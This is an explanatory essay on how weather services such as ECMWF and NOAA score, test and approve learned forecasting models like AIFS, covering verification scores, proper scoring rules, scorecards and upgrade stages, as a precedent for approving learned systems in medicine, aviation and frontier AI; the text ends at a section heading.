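# Weather forecasting as a precedent for approving learned systems in medicine, aviation and frontier AI

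## What does it mean to qualify a learned system, and why look to weather forecasting?

Qualification is the process by which an organisation decides whether it may rely on a system for a stated use. A weather service does this before changing the computer model behind its forecasts, and an aviation authority does it before letting a new type of aircraft carry passengers. For most engineered systems, reviewers could examine the written rules or equations and, with enough patience, work out what the system would do with a given input.

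A reviewer has much less to work with when assessing a learned model. Its behaviour comes from machine learning, a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of data. A reviewer with access can read those numbers but generally can't tell from them what the model will do in a new case. Approval therefore has to rest on prior tests using cases with known answers, a record of performance in live conditions, or limits on use, such as requiring a doctor to confirm each output so that a bad one does little damage. Approvals usually combine these, and the hard question is how far a good record can make up for not understanding how the model works.

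National weather services have faced this question under unusually favourable conditions, because they make forecasts every day and soon find out how good those forecasts were. Since early 2025, some have also put learned models into daily operation. This makes them a natural precedent for hospitals, aviation authorities and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models, which now write software and carry out long tasks on their own). How good a precedent they are depends on what a weather service does.

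### From observations to a public forecast

A forecast starts with measurements of temperature, pressure, wind and humidity from satellites, ground stations, ships, buoys and aircraft. These measurements leave gaps. *Using a computer model to make a forecast*, a guide from the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, mentions large areas of ocean and remote levels of the atmosphere with few or no observations. To fill the gaps, a weather service blends the measurements with a short forecast from a few hours earlier, a procedure called data assimilation. The result, called the analysis, is the service's best estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment and the starting point for the new forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works for 35 states, uses around 60 million quality-controlled observations to produce its analysis (ECMWF,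 2025).

A model then computes what the atmosphere will do next. A physics-based model solves equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture, moving the state forward a few minutes at a time and repeating this until it reaches the hour or day that the forecaster wants. A learned weather model starts from the same analysis and replaces the equations with a fitted function. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe how this works in ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System. Write *x*(*t*) for the state of the atmosphere at time *t*, a long list of temperatures, winds, humidities and so on at points around the globe. The model computes

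*x*(*t* + 6 h) = *f*( *x*(*t* − 6 h), *x*(*t*) )

and then takes its own output as the next input, so that forty passes give a ten-day forecast. This takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

ECMWF trained *f* on records of past weather, without writing the laws of motion into it. The first round of training used a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, and ECMWF adjusted the numbers in *f* to reduce the average squared error of the six-hour forecast. A further round used ECMWF's own analyses from 2016 to 2022. In that round, the model forecast up to three days ahead by repeatedly taking its own output as input, and ECMWF adjusted the numbers to reduce the same kind of error.

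Either kind of model produces guidance, which human forecasters use to prepare the official forecast. The Met Office's *What do meteorologists do?* gives an example of what forecasters add. If more cloud appears than the model predicted, the day will be cooler and the night may be colder too, which can determine whether fog forms at an airport. A meteorologist who notices the extra cloud in live observations works through these effects and changes the forecast. Meteorologists also compare models from several centres and put less confidence in a forecast when the models disagree. For severe weather, the Chief Meteorologist on shift consults colleagues and decides when and where to issue a warning, as the Met Office's *Forecasting the weather* explains. ECMWF makes its learned model's forecasts openly available, so model output can reach the public without a forecaster reviewing it, but the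 Met Office issues a warning only after the Chief Meteorologist decides to.

Someone who has to approve the model loses certain guarantees when a fitted function replaces the equations. Equations can ensure that mass stays constant or that rainfall never drops below zero. A learned model does not ensure this by default, and an earlier version of ECMWF's model often forecast negative rain. It also sometimes forecast more rain from convection (the rising air that makes showers and thunderstorms) than rain in total, which is impossible. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both faults by adding a final layer that confines the outputs to permitted ranges, and rainfall forecasts improved as a result. That layer is a limit on the system in the sense above, and it holds whatever the fitted numbers are. But it covers only the relationships that the developers thought to impose, and they did not impose conservation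 of mass or energy.

This contrast is only partial, because people don't fully understand physics-based weather models and do understand something about learned ones. Physics-based models contain approximations that their developers tune, sometimes with the scores in mind, and they have systematic biases, as Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*. Nobody deduces the quality of such a model from its equations either. Learned models still depend on physics-based ones, which supply most of their training data and the analysis from which each forecast begins.

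### Learned models in daily use

ECMWF took its learned model, AIFS, into operation on 25 February 2025. An ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of what might happen, followed on 1 July, when ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models. Version 2 of AIFS went live on 12 May 2026, together with an upgrade of ECMWF's physics-based system (ECMWF, 2026). In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched a family of learned models on 17 December 2025 (ForecastWatch, 2026, *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models*). The family is named after the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS), which NOAA staff describe as an emulator of the agency's physics-based model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). Other services have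 moved more slowly. In the summer of 2026, learned models were not yet a routine part of the Met Office's forecasts, according to its article *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*.

At ECMWF, "operational" means that the forecasts are openly available and that staff support the system around the clock, not that the older model has been retired.

Three habits of the weather services bear on how other fields might approve learned systems:

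- Scoring against outcomes: the service compares its forecasts with the ground truth, meaning the weather that then occurred, and asks how much they improve on a baseline such as the long-term average or the current model.
- Parallel running: the service operates a candidate model on live inputs beside the current one, without relying on its output, before deciding whether to switch.
- Forecaster oversight: a trained person stands between the guidance and the official forecast, and can correct the guidance or set it aside.

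Terms vary between fields. Meteorologists call the scoring "verification", a word that aviation engineers use for showing that a design meets its requirements. Meteorologists use "skill" to mean the improvement over the baseline, as a fraction of the baseline's error. The Met Office calls its form of parallel running a "parallel suite". The equivalent in medicine is a "silent trial", in which a model runs on real patients' data without affecting their care.

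### A weak claim and a strong claim

Arguing from analogy means inferring that what worked in one case will work in a similar one. The argument is only as good as the similarity in the features that made it work. The weather precedent could support either of two very different conclusions.

The weak claim is that other fields should copy specific habits. For any one habit and any one field, it needs the following to be true:

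1. The habit improves the weather services' own decisions about which models to rely on, and for what.
2. The other field can carry it out. Scoring needs an outcome that somebody observes, soon enough and often enough to be of use. Parallel running needs live inputs and a way of keeping the candidate's output from affecting anything. Oversight needs a person who can tell a bad output from a good one in the time available.
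3. The benefit in that field is worth the cost.

A record need not replace any other kind of evidence. A hospital could score a model's predictions every month and still require a clinical trial first. The weak claim can also hold in part, since a field might have good outcome data to score predictions against but no practical way to run two systems side by side.

The strong claim is that a good live record is enough to qualify a learned system, without any understanding of its workings. Spelled out as an argument from the weather, it goes like this:

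1. Weather services qualify learned models on their live record alone.
2. They are right to do so, because the record is a reliable guide to how the models will do in cases still to come.
3. The other field resembles weather forecasting in whatever makes premise 2 true.
4. Therefore a good live record is enough in that field too.

Readers will doubt premise 3 most, and it has to be settled separately for each field. But even the first two premises, which concern only the weather, are less certain than they seem.

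On premise 1, ECMWF's public case for AIFS does consist largely of scores, and nobody there had to explain what the fitted numbers mean before the model went live. Yet Moldovan and colleagues write that trust in such a model takes more than strong overall scores, because forecasters also want physically plausible output and weather patterns that they recognise. ECMWF acted on this in version 2. AIFS tends to smooth out detail in its forecasts, because training on squared error penalises a storm in slightly the wrong place more than a vague blur. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that version 2 smooths less and scores slightly worse on standard error measures as a result, but they judged its forecasts more useful. That expert judgement overrode the scores, and it drew on an understanding of the atmosphere, if not of the model. Meteorologists can check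 a learned model's output against a well-developed physical theory. The strong claim omits that theory, and a field without one would rely on the record much more heavily than ECMWF does.

Some of the evidence that ECMWF staff cite concerns individual events rather than average performance. In January 2025 heavy snow fell on the Gulf Coast of the United States, an event with a return period of roughly 100 years and no clear counterpart in the training data. AIFS forecast it ten days ahead, earlier than the physics-based model did. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, say that such events give confidence that the model has learnt a representation of atmospheric physics and is not merely reproducing old weather. That is an inference about how the model works, which the strong claim says an approver can do without. It is also fairly weak, because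 it rests on one event selected after it happened. A fair test would also count the rare snowstorms that the model forecast but that never came. Still, a correct forecast of something with no close precedent is hard to explain as copying.

Premise 2 is harder to defend when conditions change. The upgrade of ECMWF's physics-based system in May 2026 changed the analysis from which AIFS starts. Chantry and colleagues found that the existing learned models did worse with the new analysis, although the models themselves had not changed. ECMWF had to retrain them on data that included five months of prototype data from the upgraded system. Even after retraining, errors in near-surface temperature over parts of the Arctic were 30% larger than the previous version's when ECMWF scored each version against its own starting analysis, though the losses were less evident against direct observations. The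 old AIFS's good record depended on its inputs as well as the model, so it stopped being a reliable guide once the inputs changed. The episode also supports the weak claim, because ECMWF discovered the problem before the switch by testing the old models on the new analysis.

A record can also be good for one use and poor for a related one. NOAA's AIGFS forecasts the track of a tropical cyclone better than the agency's physics-based model does, but forecasts its strength less well, according to Ocean News' *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. The developers had scored both quantities, but poor performance is more worrying in a quantity that nobody scores. Dueben and colleagues warn that as evaluation shapes development more closely, models may do well on everything that developers test and so earn trust that the untested parts do not deserve. They expect this of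 physics-based models as well as learned ones. Premise 2 is therefore plausible only for a stated quantity, with stable inputs, over the range of conditions that the record covers.

Hardly anyone outside meteorology could check the equations of a physics-based weather model, yet people rely on its forecasts. In a survey the Met Office published in 2026, around 80% of respondents said they would be confident making weather-related decisions with physics-based forecasts, and around 40% said the same of potential AI forecasts. About a fifth did not know how accurate the AI forecasts would be, compared with fewer than 1% for physics-based ones. Edward Pope, the study's lead author, calls this rational scepticism from people with no direct experience of the new forecasts. If he is right, the public trusts the older models because it has seen them do well for decades. That trust does not seem foolish,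 even though most people don't understand the models. But they are trusting an institution whose experts know the equations, which is different from an institution trusting a model that none of its own staff can explain.

Weather services have not yet relied on a learned model with nothing physics-based behind it. ECMWF runs AIFS alongside its older system, and NOAA's new family includes an ensemble that pools learned and physics-based forecasts and beats either kind alone on most measures. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the closest thing to a test of a learned model on its own, a prototype that forecasts directly from observations. It does not start from an analysis or train on a reconstruction of past weather. So far it uses only a limited subset of the available observations, and ECMWF's operational forecasts do not depend on it.

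## How are weather forecasts scored?

Scoring a forecast seems to need only a comparison with the weather that followed, but the result depends heavily on how the comparison is made. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into one table:

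| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert saw a "serious fallacy" in treating forecasting a tornado and forecasting none as equally difficult when tornadoes are so rare.

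Yet Finley's forecasts did contain information. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and fewer than 1% of the others. The percentage correct doesn't reflect this because a tornado was unlikely even when he forecast one. Changing all 100 of his tornado forecasts to "no tornado" would have corrected 72 errors and introduced 28, which would have raised his percentage correct but made his forecasts useless.

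Other measures soon followed. Gilbert left out the correct "no tornado" forecasts and subtracted the hits expected by chance (about two, for 100 tornado forecasts placed at random), which gave Finley 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, 28 of 51, and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he raised a false alarm, 72 of 2,752, for a score of 0.523. Both measures are 0 for random forecasts and 1 for perfect ones, and meteorologists still use both. The main difference is that Gilbert's penalizes false alarms more heavily, so choosing between them involves a judgment about how much false alarms matter. Gilbert's formula counts the 72 false alarms alongside only 51 tornadoes, while Peirce's divides them by the 2,752 tornado-free occasions.

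The tornado records used to score Finley's forecasts were doubtful too. He warned that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the districts, so some forecasts counted as false alarms may have been followed by tornadoes that nobody reported.

### Skill depends on the baseline

Gilbert's objection was that Finley had not compared himself with anything. Meteorologists now build the comparison into the score. If *E* is the forecast's error and *E*₀ is the baseline's error on the same occasions, then

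skill = 1 − *E* / *E*₀

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the baseline has 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. Finley made 95 errors, and his skill depends on which baseline they are compared with. Never forecasting a tornado would have produced 51 errors, so his skill against that baseline is −0.86. Issuing 100 tornado forecasts at random would have produced about 147, so his skill against that baseline is +0.36.

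Random guessing is usually too easy a baseline. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which works under the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), suggests in an online guide using the long-term average or "persistence", a forecast of no change from the latest observation. Even the long-term average can be too easy to beat. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear trend. Measured against the average of all those summers, the forecasts had a skill of about 0.36. Measured against a simple statistical forecast based on the previous summer, their skill was about 0.23. A claim that a model has skill therefore means little until the baseline is known, and the baseline ought to be whatever people would use without the model.

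### Scoring probabilities

Finley had to answer yes or no when the best answer was often "probably not, but the risk is much higher than usual". A probability can express that, but it needs a different kind of score. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed one in 1950.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about what scoring does to forecasters. It is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather, so a forecaster may be tempted to announce something other than what he expects. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system". In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, his score is

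*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

where *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version adds a matching term for the event not happening, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

A short calculation shows why hedging does not pay. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is *q* and announces *p*. If it rains, the penalty is (1 − *p*)², and if it stays dry, the penalty is *p*². By the forecaster's own lights, the expected penalty is

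*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster cannot change the last term. The term before it is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the forecaster does best by announcing the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. It is strictly proper if, as here, any other announcement does worse.

Many natural-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, the expected penalty would be *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*, which is smallest at *p* = 0 whenever *q* is below one half. A forecaster who thought a tornado had a 28% chance would do best to announce 0%, the same problem that Finley's percentage had. A proper score removes the reason to misreport a belief, but the belief may still be inaccurate.

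Take a forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain on 30 days, of which 24 turn out wet, and 10% on another 70 days, of which 7 turn out wet. The penalties are:

- 80% days: 24 × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8² = 4.8
- 10% days: 7 × 0.9² + 63 × 0.1² = 6.3

The squared errors total 11.1 over 100 days, so the Brier score is 0.111. It rained on 31 of those days. Forecasting a 31% chance of rain every day would have scored 0.31 × 0.69, or 0.214. The forecaster's skill against that baseline is therefore 1 − 0.111/0.214, or about 0.48.

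In 1973 Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

*B* = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, group the days by the probability announced.

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability announced and how often the event then happened. Despite its name it is a penalty, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster has 0.
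- Resolution is the average squared gap between how often the event happened in each group and how often it happened overall. It is large when the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.
- Uncertainty is *o*(1 − *o*), where *o* is the overall frequency of the event. It depends on the weather alone.

The table compares the forecaster above with two others over the same 100 days. One exaggerates, announcing 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 10%. The other announces 31% every day.

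| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 10% | 0 | 0.103 | 0.214 | 0.111 | 0.48 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.019 | 0.103 | 0.214 | 0.130 | 0.39 |
| 31% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0 |

The forecaster who always says 31% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one day from another, so calibration alone is weak evidence that a model is good. The exaggerating forecaster knows as much as the first forecaster but states probabilities that are too extreme. Siegert shows that the reliability penalty is exactly how much the score would improve if each announced probability were replaced with how often the event occurred after that forecast. A weather service can often make this correction by using past forecasts to adjust new ones. It cannot add resolution this way, because the model must already be able to tell the days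 apart.

The uncertainty term also explains why raw Brier scores from different places or events are not comparable. A forecaster who gave a 1.8% chance of a tornado on every one of Finley's occasions would have scored 0.018, which looks far better than 0.111 but shows no skill. Converting Finley's "tornado" forecasts to 28% and his "no tornado" forecasts to 0.9%, with hindsight, would give a score of 0.015 and a skill of about 0.14.

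### What makes a forecast good?

A good score is only part of what people want from a forecast. Murphy (1993) distinguished three kinds of goodness in *What is a good forecast?* Consistency is how closely the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is how closely the forecast matches what happened, and includes accuracy. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

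Proper scoring connects consistency with quality because forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. This connection breaks when they leave out their doubt. Murphy described the widespread habit of ignoring uncertainty as an extreme form of inconsistency, and Brown quotes him in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* to support probability forecasts.

Value is harder to measure because it depends on the user. The guide from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research points out that a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate but nearly worthless. Conversely, a model's forecast of isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots would score poorly on most standard measures, though it could be very useful to a forecaster writing the public forecast.

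The 100 days of rain forecasts show how much the value of the same forecasts can vary between users. Suppose that each wet day costs an unprotected business £100, and that protection costs £30 a day. Without a forecast, the business would pay £3,000 to protect itself every day or lose £3,100 by never doing so. With the forecasts, it pays £900 to protect itself on the 80% days and loses £700 on the seven other wet days. The total is £1,600, so the forecasts save it nearly half of the £3,000. A second business faces the same losses but can protect itself for £5 a day. It should do so whenever the chance of rain is above 5%, which means every day, with or without the forecasts. The second business therefore gains nothing from the forecasts, although their skill is 0.48 for both businesses.

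Murphy also warned that a forecast's value does not always rise with its quality, at least when quality is judged by a single measure. A model can therefore improve its score and become less useful. This matters for qualification because a score chosen without considering the intended use may not measure what that use requires.

### Comparing two models on a scorecard

Weather services compare models on a scorecard, a large grid of coloured cells, because no single number covers every use. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for version 2 of AIFS, its learned model, compares that version with the previous one, using forecasts started twice a day from January to March 2026. The rows are variables such as temperature, wind speed and pressure, many of them at several heights. The columns cover 11 regions, from the tropics to the Arctic, and each region has a cell for every lead time (how far ahead the forecast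 is for) from one to ten days.

Blue cells show where the new version did better and red cells where it did worse, with stronger colour for larger differences. A frame round a cell marks a difference statistically significant at the 99.7% level, and ECMWF greys out differences that fall short of 95%. The stricter level is sensible because the grid has several thousand cells, and at the 95% level two equally good models would still appear to differ in about one cell in twenty. Chance differences also tend to cluster, because a model that happens to do well over Europe on day five will probably do well there on day six.

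The scorecard shows scores against ECMWF's own analyses and, separately, against direct observations. Observations are more independent than analyses, which come partly from a model, but they don't cover the whole globe as analyses do. The two sets of scores can differ, as they did on the size of version 2's temperature errors in the Arctic. People deciding whether to switch models can use the scorecard, but they still have to judge whether better wind forecasts over the North Atlantic outweigh worse temperature forecasts elsewhere.

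As well as error, the scorecard measures "activity", which is how strongly a model's forecasts vary around normal conditions. ECMWF needs this measure because a model can reduce its average error by forecasting weather that varies too little. Forecasts should be as active as the real atmosphere, so more activity is not always better, and the scorecard gives it separate colours, purple for more active and green for less.

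### When the score is also the training target

Brier worried that forecasters would focus on their scores instead of the weather. Machine learning does something similar by design, because training fits a model to a chosen measure of error. When developers also judge the model by that measure, any weakness in the measure can carry over to the model.

The best-known weakness of squared error is the double penalty. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring towns, with equal chances, and nothing on the other. A forecast that picks one town will be right half the time. The other half, it misses the rain in one town and predicts rain that never comes in the other, so the same mistake counts twice, for a penalty of 10² + 10² = 200. Its average penalty is 100. Forecasting no rain also gives 100. Forecasting 5 mm for both towns gives 5² + 5² = 50 every time, so it scores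 best even though rain in both towns is impossible.

In general, the forecast that minimises squared error is the average of all the possible outcomes, and an average is smoother than any of them. Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, describes the consequence as a trade-off between accuracy and activity. The arithmetic is simple for an unbiased forecast. Let the real departures from normal have a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast departures a standard deviation of *a*, with a correlation of *r* between them. The mean squared error is then

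1 + *a*² − 2*ra*

which is smallest when *a* = *r*. If *r* is 0.6, a forecast with only 60% of the real variability has an error of 0.64, and a forecast with fully realistic variability has an error of 0.80. Correlation falls as forecasts reach further ahead, so the incentive to smooth grows. This is why version 2 of AIFS could become more realistic and score slightly worse.

A smooth forecast is fine if the user wants an average. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) simulates 10,000 weather outcomes and compares four forecasts that all contain the same information. The mean of the possible outcomes does best on squared error, the median on absolute error, and the 90th percentile on a score designed for that percentile. But a map of averages can mislead someone who reads it as a picture of tomorrow's weather,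 because its strongest winds will usually be too weak.

Scoring by squared error may also favour learned models, because they are trained on it and physics-based models are not. Gneiting and colleagues tested this by converting both kinds of output into probability forecasts in the same way. For one quantity at one place, they used the observed weather to find the best probability forecasts that could have been made from each model's output, provided that a higher output never meant a lower forecast. They then compared the scores. Shrinking a model's numbers towards the average does not change its score under this method. GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, still beat ECMWF's leading physics-based model, so smoothing alone does not explain its lead. The method scores one quantity at one place at a time, so it does not test whether the parts of a forecast fit together into possible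 weather.

Training on a better score also helps. Ben-Bouallègue notes that when probability forecasts are scored with a proper rule, making them more reliable also improves the score, so accuracy and realistic variability no longer conflict. Proper scoring rules can be used for training as well as testing, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) recommended in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* well before learned weather models existed. In the example of the two towns, an ensemble model can put the storm over one town in half of its forecasts and over the other in the rest. Each forecast then describes a possible day, and the ensemble as a whole shows the uncertainty about where the storm will hit. Newer ensemble models show very little smoothing, according to Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*.

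The problem of the shared score is not fully solved, though, and Bröcker and colleagues list it among their open questions. If evaluators score a model with the measure developers trained it on, the evaluation is partly circular, but if they use a different measure, they may penalise the model for failing at something it was not trained to do.

In October 2025 more than 200 specialists met to discuss how to evaluate learned models before operational use. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports their main conclusion, that the scores used in training shape how models behave. Training with some scores makes forecasts too smooth, while training with others leads models to predict too much rain. The participants wanted fair and transparent scores, and practical tools for detecting unrealistic or physically inconsistent forecasts.

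A plan for comparing learned and physics-based models followed the meeting. It uses a shared global dataset and covers extremes, tropical cyclones and physical consistency as well as basic skill. It gives particular weight to Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions, which global studies often neglect. It also aims to keep the test data separate from the developers' training data, because a model can score well on data it was trained on without being able to forecast.

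### Checks of physical realism

If a physics-based model breaks a conservation law that its designers built in, they know there is a mistake. Bröcker and colleagues write that physical realism in a learned model is "at best an acquired trait". Evaluators can check for it in the cases they have, but they have less reason than with a physics-based model to expect it in new cases.

Storm Ciarán, which struck the UK and other parts of Europe in November 2023, shows that a model with a good headline score can still forecast damaging winds poorly. Learned models generally forecast the storm's track correctly and reproduced its large-scale structure. However, they underestimated its strongest winds, and they did worse on its smaller damaging features than physics-based models of similar resolution. Their forecasts therefore served users who needed to know where the storm would go, but not those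 who needed to know whether its winds would damage buildings. This was a fairly ordinary case, since storms that form in the same way are common in the training record. Bröcker and colleagues leave open how learned models handle storms with very unusual dynamics.

They propose a broader set of tests, including:

- standard checks of physical consistency, such as whether winds and pressure stay in their usual balance, with tools that anyone can run on a new model
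- set scenarios such as European windstorms, tropical cyclones and heatwaves
- scores against actual observations as well as analyses
- criteria on which learned models are known to do badly, since whoever supplies a forecast has an incentive to choose flattering ones

They admit that the last of these is hard to organise. Experienced people usually find oddities such as rain over a desert by looking at maps, and it is not obvious how to turn that into a metric.

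Ben-Bouallègue, who works at ECMWF and has co-written with Bröcker, groups such tests under three questions. Was the forecast close to what happened on this occasion? Do the model's forecasts have the same statistics as real weather, such as its average and variability? Is the forecast physically possible, given what scientists know about the atmosphere? Weather services already answer the first with verification and the second with routine diagnostics. For the third, Ben-Bouallègue borrows the word "falsification" from the philosophy of science, where it usually means rejecting a theory that an observation contradicts, and uses it to mean rejecting a forecast that contradicts well-established theory.

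In one such test, researchers added a disturbance at a single place in a learned model's starting conditions and checked whether the effects spread as they should under the laws of physics. In another, a researcher examined the part of the forecast wind that departs from its usual balance with pressure. Researchers can also run a model far beyond its normal range and check whether its weather stays plausible.

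These tests can catch errors that ordinary scores miss. Some learned models produce what Ben-Bouallègue calls hallucinations, features that look statistically normal but which anyone who understands the weather would recognise as mistakes. They barely change an average over thousands of forecasts, so someone has to look at individual forecasts. Weather services have long done this, and call it subjective verification.

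Ben-Bouallègue, an evaluation specialist at ECMWF, holds that learned models need a test against theory as well as a good live record, which counts against the strong claim that the record alone is enough. But physics-based forecasts contain artefacts too, and Ben-Bouallègue accepts that physical realism is sometimes desirable but not necessary. If a farmer needs only tomorrow's temperature, and the model has forecast it well for years, an odd wind pattern ten kilometres up may not matter. There is also no agreed way yet to measure physical realism or to set a pass mark for a given use, and specialists disagree about whether there can be one.

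## How does a learned weather model get into daily use?

There is no agreed pass mark for a new weather model, so ECMWF runs a long series of tests and then decides whether to adopt it. It developed this routine for its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which it upgrades once or twice a year. *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS* (Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues, 2018) describes the routine as it was then, when an upgrade took 9 to 12 months.

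### ECMWF's test stages

An upgrade combines about a hundred changes, which scientists develop separately, alone or in small teams. The changes then go through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tests | Scientists compare each change with a standard run of the model, at reduced resolution, for a recent summer and winter | 2 months, including the merged tests |
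| Merged tests | Staff combine related changes into ten groups or fewer and check whether they interfere with each other | |
| Incremental build | Staff assemble the new version step by step, testing each step | 2 months |
| Full-resolution experiment | Staff test the complete candidate at the resolution of the daily forecasts | 2 months |
| Beta phase | The candidate runs beside the current system, and staff can still correct it | 2 months |
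| Release candidate | ECMWF freezes the candidate, runs it at or close to real time and gives users all its output | 1 month, or 3 for a major change |

Scientists start with tests that need little computing power. A reduced-resolution test of the main forecast needs about 7% of the computing power of the daily version, so they can try many ideas. A full-resolution test of the 51-member ensemble needs 92%. But starting at reduced resolution means that a fault which appears only at full resolution goes unnoticed until staff have merged about a hundred changes, when it is harder to trace.

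Before the beta phase, ECMWF checks that the candidate reproduces the research experiment bit for bit, so staff know they are running the model they tested. Buizza and colleagues give four weeks as the minimum period of parallel running, or about three months if the resolution changes.

### Accepting a change that does not improve the scores

Buizza and colleagues write that accepting a change "will always be a judgement call". ECMWF may accept an upgrade because it improves forecasts, but it may also accept one with neutral scores because it represents the atmosphere more realistically or offers users something new. An accepted upgrade may even make some scores worse.

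One reason for this tolerance is that errors in a model can cancel out. If a model's clouds let too much sunlight through and its ground loses too much heat, the temperatures may come out about right. A scientist who corrects only the clouds will then make the temperature forecasts worse, even though the model is closer to reality and the next correction will be easier.

Scores can also mislead when a forecast is compared with its own model's analysis, because that analysis is partly built from the model's forecasts. If an upgrade makes the analysis follow the observations more closely, the short-range forecast will agree with it less and appear to get worse. Staff then have to look at direct observations and later forecast days before deciding whether to adopt the upgrade.

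This discretion could let a team talk itself into accepting a bad upgrade. ECMWF's main protection is to keep scoring the model through many upgrades, so that a series of poor decisions would eventually show up in the record. That record has been good since 2018, but it can't show whether any single decision was right.

### AIFS before and after its launch

The early stages suit a model made of many separately written parts. A learned model comes out of a single training process, which takes about three days for AIFS, and then produces a ten-day forecast in minutes. Its developers can therefore test the complete model over a whole year. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington et al., 2026) reports results from two forecasts a day throughout 2023. In the medium range, AIFS was 12 to 24 hours ahead of the IFS, meaning that its six-day forecast was about as good as an IFS forecast for five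 to five and a half days ahead.

AIFS also had a live record. ECMWF released the first experimental version in October 2023, then ran AIFS four times a day and published the forecasts for 16 months before the launch. But the model changed during that time. According to ECMWF's version history, the first version had a grid spacing of about 111 km, and its successor in January 2024 had about 32 km. ECMWF added rainfall in February 2024. The version launched in February 2025 was retrained and had new variables such as soil moisture. Most of the 16-month record therefore came from earlier versions, and ECMWF needed the tests on past weather to show that the new version was at least as good.

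Those tests need weather that the model has not trained on. The 2025 version had trained on data up to 2022, which left 2023 for testing. But Moldovan and colleagues found that extra training data, much of it recent, accounted for most of the improvement in the upper-air forecasts. Developers therefore have a good reason to train on the latest years, which leaves fewer years for testing. According to ECMWF's *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* (2026), the training data for version 2 of the ensemble model ran to 2024. Its published scorecards cover January to March 2026.

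Evaluation continued after the launch, with AIFS running "side by side" with the IFS (ECMWF, 2025). Pinnington and colleagues wrote that ECMWF could now begin to understand how the model handled individual events, with feedback from forecasters.

One fault in the launched version shows why that feedback matters. At certain points, including one in the Fens of eastern England and another in southern Mongolia, AIFS kept forecasting rain day after day under clear skies. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* traces the fault to training that gave soil moisture too much weight, which led the model to learn a link between soil moisture and rain that does not exist in nature. The false rain disappeared after ECMWF cut that weight by a factor of 100 and retrained the model.

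The corrected model had about the same overall skill as the faulty one, so average scores would have given little sign of the problem. ECMWF (2025) announced the fix as live on 31 July 2025, although its version history gives 27 August. Either way, the faulty version was in daily use for at least five months. Physics-based models have such faults too. ECMWF made an emergency correction to soil moisture in the IFS on 14 May 2025 and later apologised for not telling users sooner (ECMWF, 2025).

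AIFS version 2 entered its release candidate phase on 14 April 2026 and launched four weeks later, on 12 May. The upgraded IFS launched the same day, after a release candidate phase of nearly twelve weeks that began on 19 February (ECMWF, 2026). The two had to switch together because the old AIFS did worse when it started from the new IFS analysis.

### NOAA's route to launch

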